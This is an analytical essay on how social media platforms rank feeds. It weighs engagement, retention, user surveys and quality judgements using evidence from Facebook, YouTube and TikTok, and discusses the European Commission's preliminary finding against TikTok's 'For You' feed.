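| Ranking by engagement makes people spend more time and return more often than a chronological feed does | Users in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day |
| Giving weight to quality often increases long-term retention | Facebook users whose feeds lacked some quality measures were less active after two years |
| Quality and predicted engagement often conflict | Facebook found in 2019 that posts with high predicted engagement were more likely to be low in quality by its own scoring |
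| Posts that engage a diverse audience tend to be better | Facebook found higher quality in comments that appealed across political lines |
| Survey answers tend to agree with measures of quality | Comments that Facebook users rated highly involved less bullying and incivility |
| Using survey predictions can increase retention | None that is clear, though several platforms reported it privately |
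| Ranking changes rarely have measurable effects on satisfaction or well-being | Effects on broad attitudes in the Meta election experiments were below 0.05 SD |
| Few people use the controls that platforms give them | Between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had opted out of the ranked feed |

The participants knew things that outsiders cannot easily learn, such as the results of experiments lasting years. But they mostly shared this knowledge without naming the platform or showing the data, so readers have to take it on trust. The paper opens by saying there is "much unrealized potential" in signals other than engagement, and people who doubted this may have been less likely to attend. Much of the public evidence comes from leaked Facebook documents, so it mainly concerns one company. The proposition that surveys help retention matters most here, but it has the weakest public support.

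Retention matters because it is closer than engagement to what the companies want. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham (2023) argues that managers care most about how many people use the platform each day over the long run, and would give up a lot of engagement to increase that number. Most listed platforms report active users every quarter, but he knows of none that reports total engagement. Engagement is therefore a proxy even for what the company wants, and some of its failures harm the company as well as its users.

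Short tests can hide those costs. Cunningham and colleagues say that experiments to decide on a launch typically last one or two weeks, while companies may withhold a change from some users for six to twelve months to measure its lasting effects. When Facebook removed quality measures from some users' feeds, mostly ones against clickbait and pages overloaded with ads, those users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by about three months it had recovered and begun to exceed the comparison group's.

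Part of the repair may therefore be to optimize retention over a long enough period that a company has reason to remove clickbait without asking anyone about it. But retention does not distinguish satisfied users from people who return every day to something they wish they had never started using, like the students who would have paid to get TikTok off their campus.

Cunningham and colleagues also report a test of Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" ranking, which was meant as a repair but ended up rewarding divisive posts. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and compared users of the new ranking with a group that had gone without it for six months. General well-being was the same in both groups. The change apparently did not improve well-being as Zuckerberg had promised, but by this measure it did not make people worse off either. In another comparison that year, the number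 of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%.

### What users cannot report about one post

A survey about a video measures one viewer's opinion of it. YouTube gives the example of a viewer who is very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. A system that perfectly predicted her survey answers would recommend more such videos to her. YouTube uses human evaluators to judge whether videos are authoritative or "borderline", trains models to copy their judgements, and lets these judgements override viewers' satisfaction. It reports that demoting borderline videos in 2019 led Americans to spend 70% less time watching those recommended from channels they did not subscribe to.

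Facebook tried asking users about effects on others by having them judge whether posts were "good for the world". It found that users judged the posts with the greatest reach to be good for the world less often, and bad for it more often, than the average post. But people will disagree about which political posts are good for the world, much as participants in Milli and colleagues' study objected to attacks on their own side and tolerated attacks on the other.

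Surveys about single videos also miss harms that come from watching many of them. A man might find each of 90 short videos worth the 40 seconds it took, and still regret having spent an hour on them. He could report that regret in a survey about the whole evening, and some platforms do ask about whole sessions, but Cunningham and colleagues report that most ranking changes affect overall satisfaction too little to detect reliably. Training a ranker on such answers would be harder still, because each answer covers dozens of videos.

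The company also decides how much the survey counts. Suppose engagement correlates at −0.2 with the value users would place on a post, while the survey prediction correlates at +0.2 with that value and not at all with engagement. The ranker adds the two, both measured in standard deviations, and picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 posts.

| Weight on the survey prediction (engagement has a weight of 1) | Engagement of the chosen post | Value of the chosen post |
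|---|---|---|
| 0 | +3.24 SD | −0.65 SD |
| 0.5 | +2.90 SD | −0.29 SD |
| 1 | +2.29 SD | 0 |
| 2 | +1.45 SD | +0.29 SD |

Searching more posts makes the result worse for users if the weight on predicted survey answers is below 1, and better if it is above 1. A company can run an honest survey, predict the answers as well as anyone can, and still harm its users by giving the prediction too little weight. Meta's experience with Reels suggests that the real trade-off is less severe, but Meta chose the question and describes the boost for videos of high predicted interest as "modest". Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used surveys, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute calls their use as recommendation signals "far from pervasive".

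### What the European Commission wants from TikTok

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Digital Services Act by drawing people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, including ones about sadness, isolation and body image. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission thinks TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor did enough to reduce it. In its view, the feed remained too repetitive despite TikTok's efforts to vary it, and the "not interested" button was too weak because the algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch than to their requests to see less of something.

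Suppose a ranker scores each video by adding 0.01 for each predicted second of viewing and subtracting 4 times the predicted probability of a tap on "not interested". It predicts that a teenager will watch a weight-loss video for 40 seconds, with a 5% chance of tapping the button, and a comedy clip for 20 seconds, with a 1% chance. The weight-loss video scores 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 and the comedy clip scores 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16. The ranker shows her the weight-loss video first, although she is five times as likely to object to it. Doubling the penalty or ignoring viewing time would reverse the order.

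The Commission suggests both kinds of change. It wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok rejects the findings. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* reports that a spokesperson told Reuters the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how the platform works. The company said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* notes that the findings do not prejudge the outcome.

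Giving more weight to explicit preferences would help the users who express them. Cunningham and colleagues found that on most platforms only a few percent of users use the controls for doing so, though one platform increased participation tenfold by prompting people and making the controls easier to find. Defaults matter even more. An internal Meta document reported that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

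Ignoring viewing time would affect everyone, with less predictable results. YouTube adopted watch time because clicks had served viewers badly. If TikTok drops it, likes, comments and shares will probably count for more, and comments and shares rewarded divisive posts on Facebook. The Commission also objects to the way likes lead to more of the same, so removing viewing time would leave part of the loop in place. TikTok could instead ignore viewing time only for sensitive subjects. Facebook did something similar in 2021, when it stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

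Surveys about interest could do harm. A teenager with an eating disorder might sincerely say that weight-loss videos match her interests "a great deal", and Meta's Reels model would then learn to send her more. The Commission is concerned about her health, which she may not judge well at the time, so better information about her preferences would not be enough.

### Correction or a new proxy?

The companies corrected some real mistakes. Ranking by watch time fixed a fault in ranking by clicks that hurt both viewers and YouTube, and ratings let YouTube discount time that viewers regretted. YouTube still uses clicks, watch time, likes and shares, and has added predicted survey responses and human judgements of quality. An objective with more parts leaves out less, and if the parts have different faults, a video that is bad for the person watching is less likely to do well on all of them.

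Every measure so far has had a fault that people discovered only after relying on it. In 2012, YouTube presented watch time as a sign of happier viewers, but it later added surveys because watch time was not a reliable sign. It then added human evaluators because people who believe the Earth is flat could report being satisfied with videos promoting that belief. This process has no obvious end. It might not need one if each fault is smaller than the last, but nobody has measured this.

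The repairs also mostly served the companies. Meta says its Reels model increased engagement and retention, and Bakhshi and colleagues picked their question because it predicted whether people would return. YouTube argues that borderline videos cost it money because many advertisers refuse to appear beside them. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, revising a proxy protects the designer only if she judges each revision by everything she cares about. A company that judges revisions by retention will correct faults that drive people away but may never correct those that keep them watching against their better judgement.

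The evidence of correction would be much stronger if a company kept a change that users valued even though it permanently lost users as a result. Facebook came closest in 2018, when it accepted a fall in time spent, but its tests indicated that the change had increased the number of people using Facebook each day. TikTok may provide a harder case if the Commission confirms its findings, because a feed that ignores viewing time could comply with the law but hold people's attention less well.
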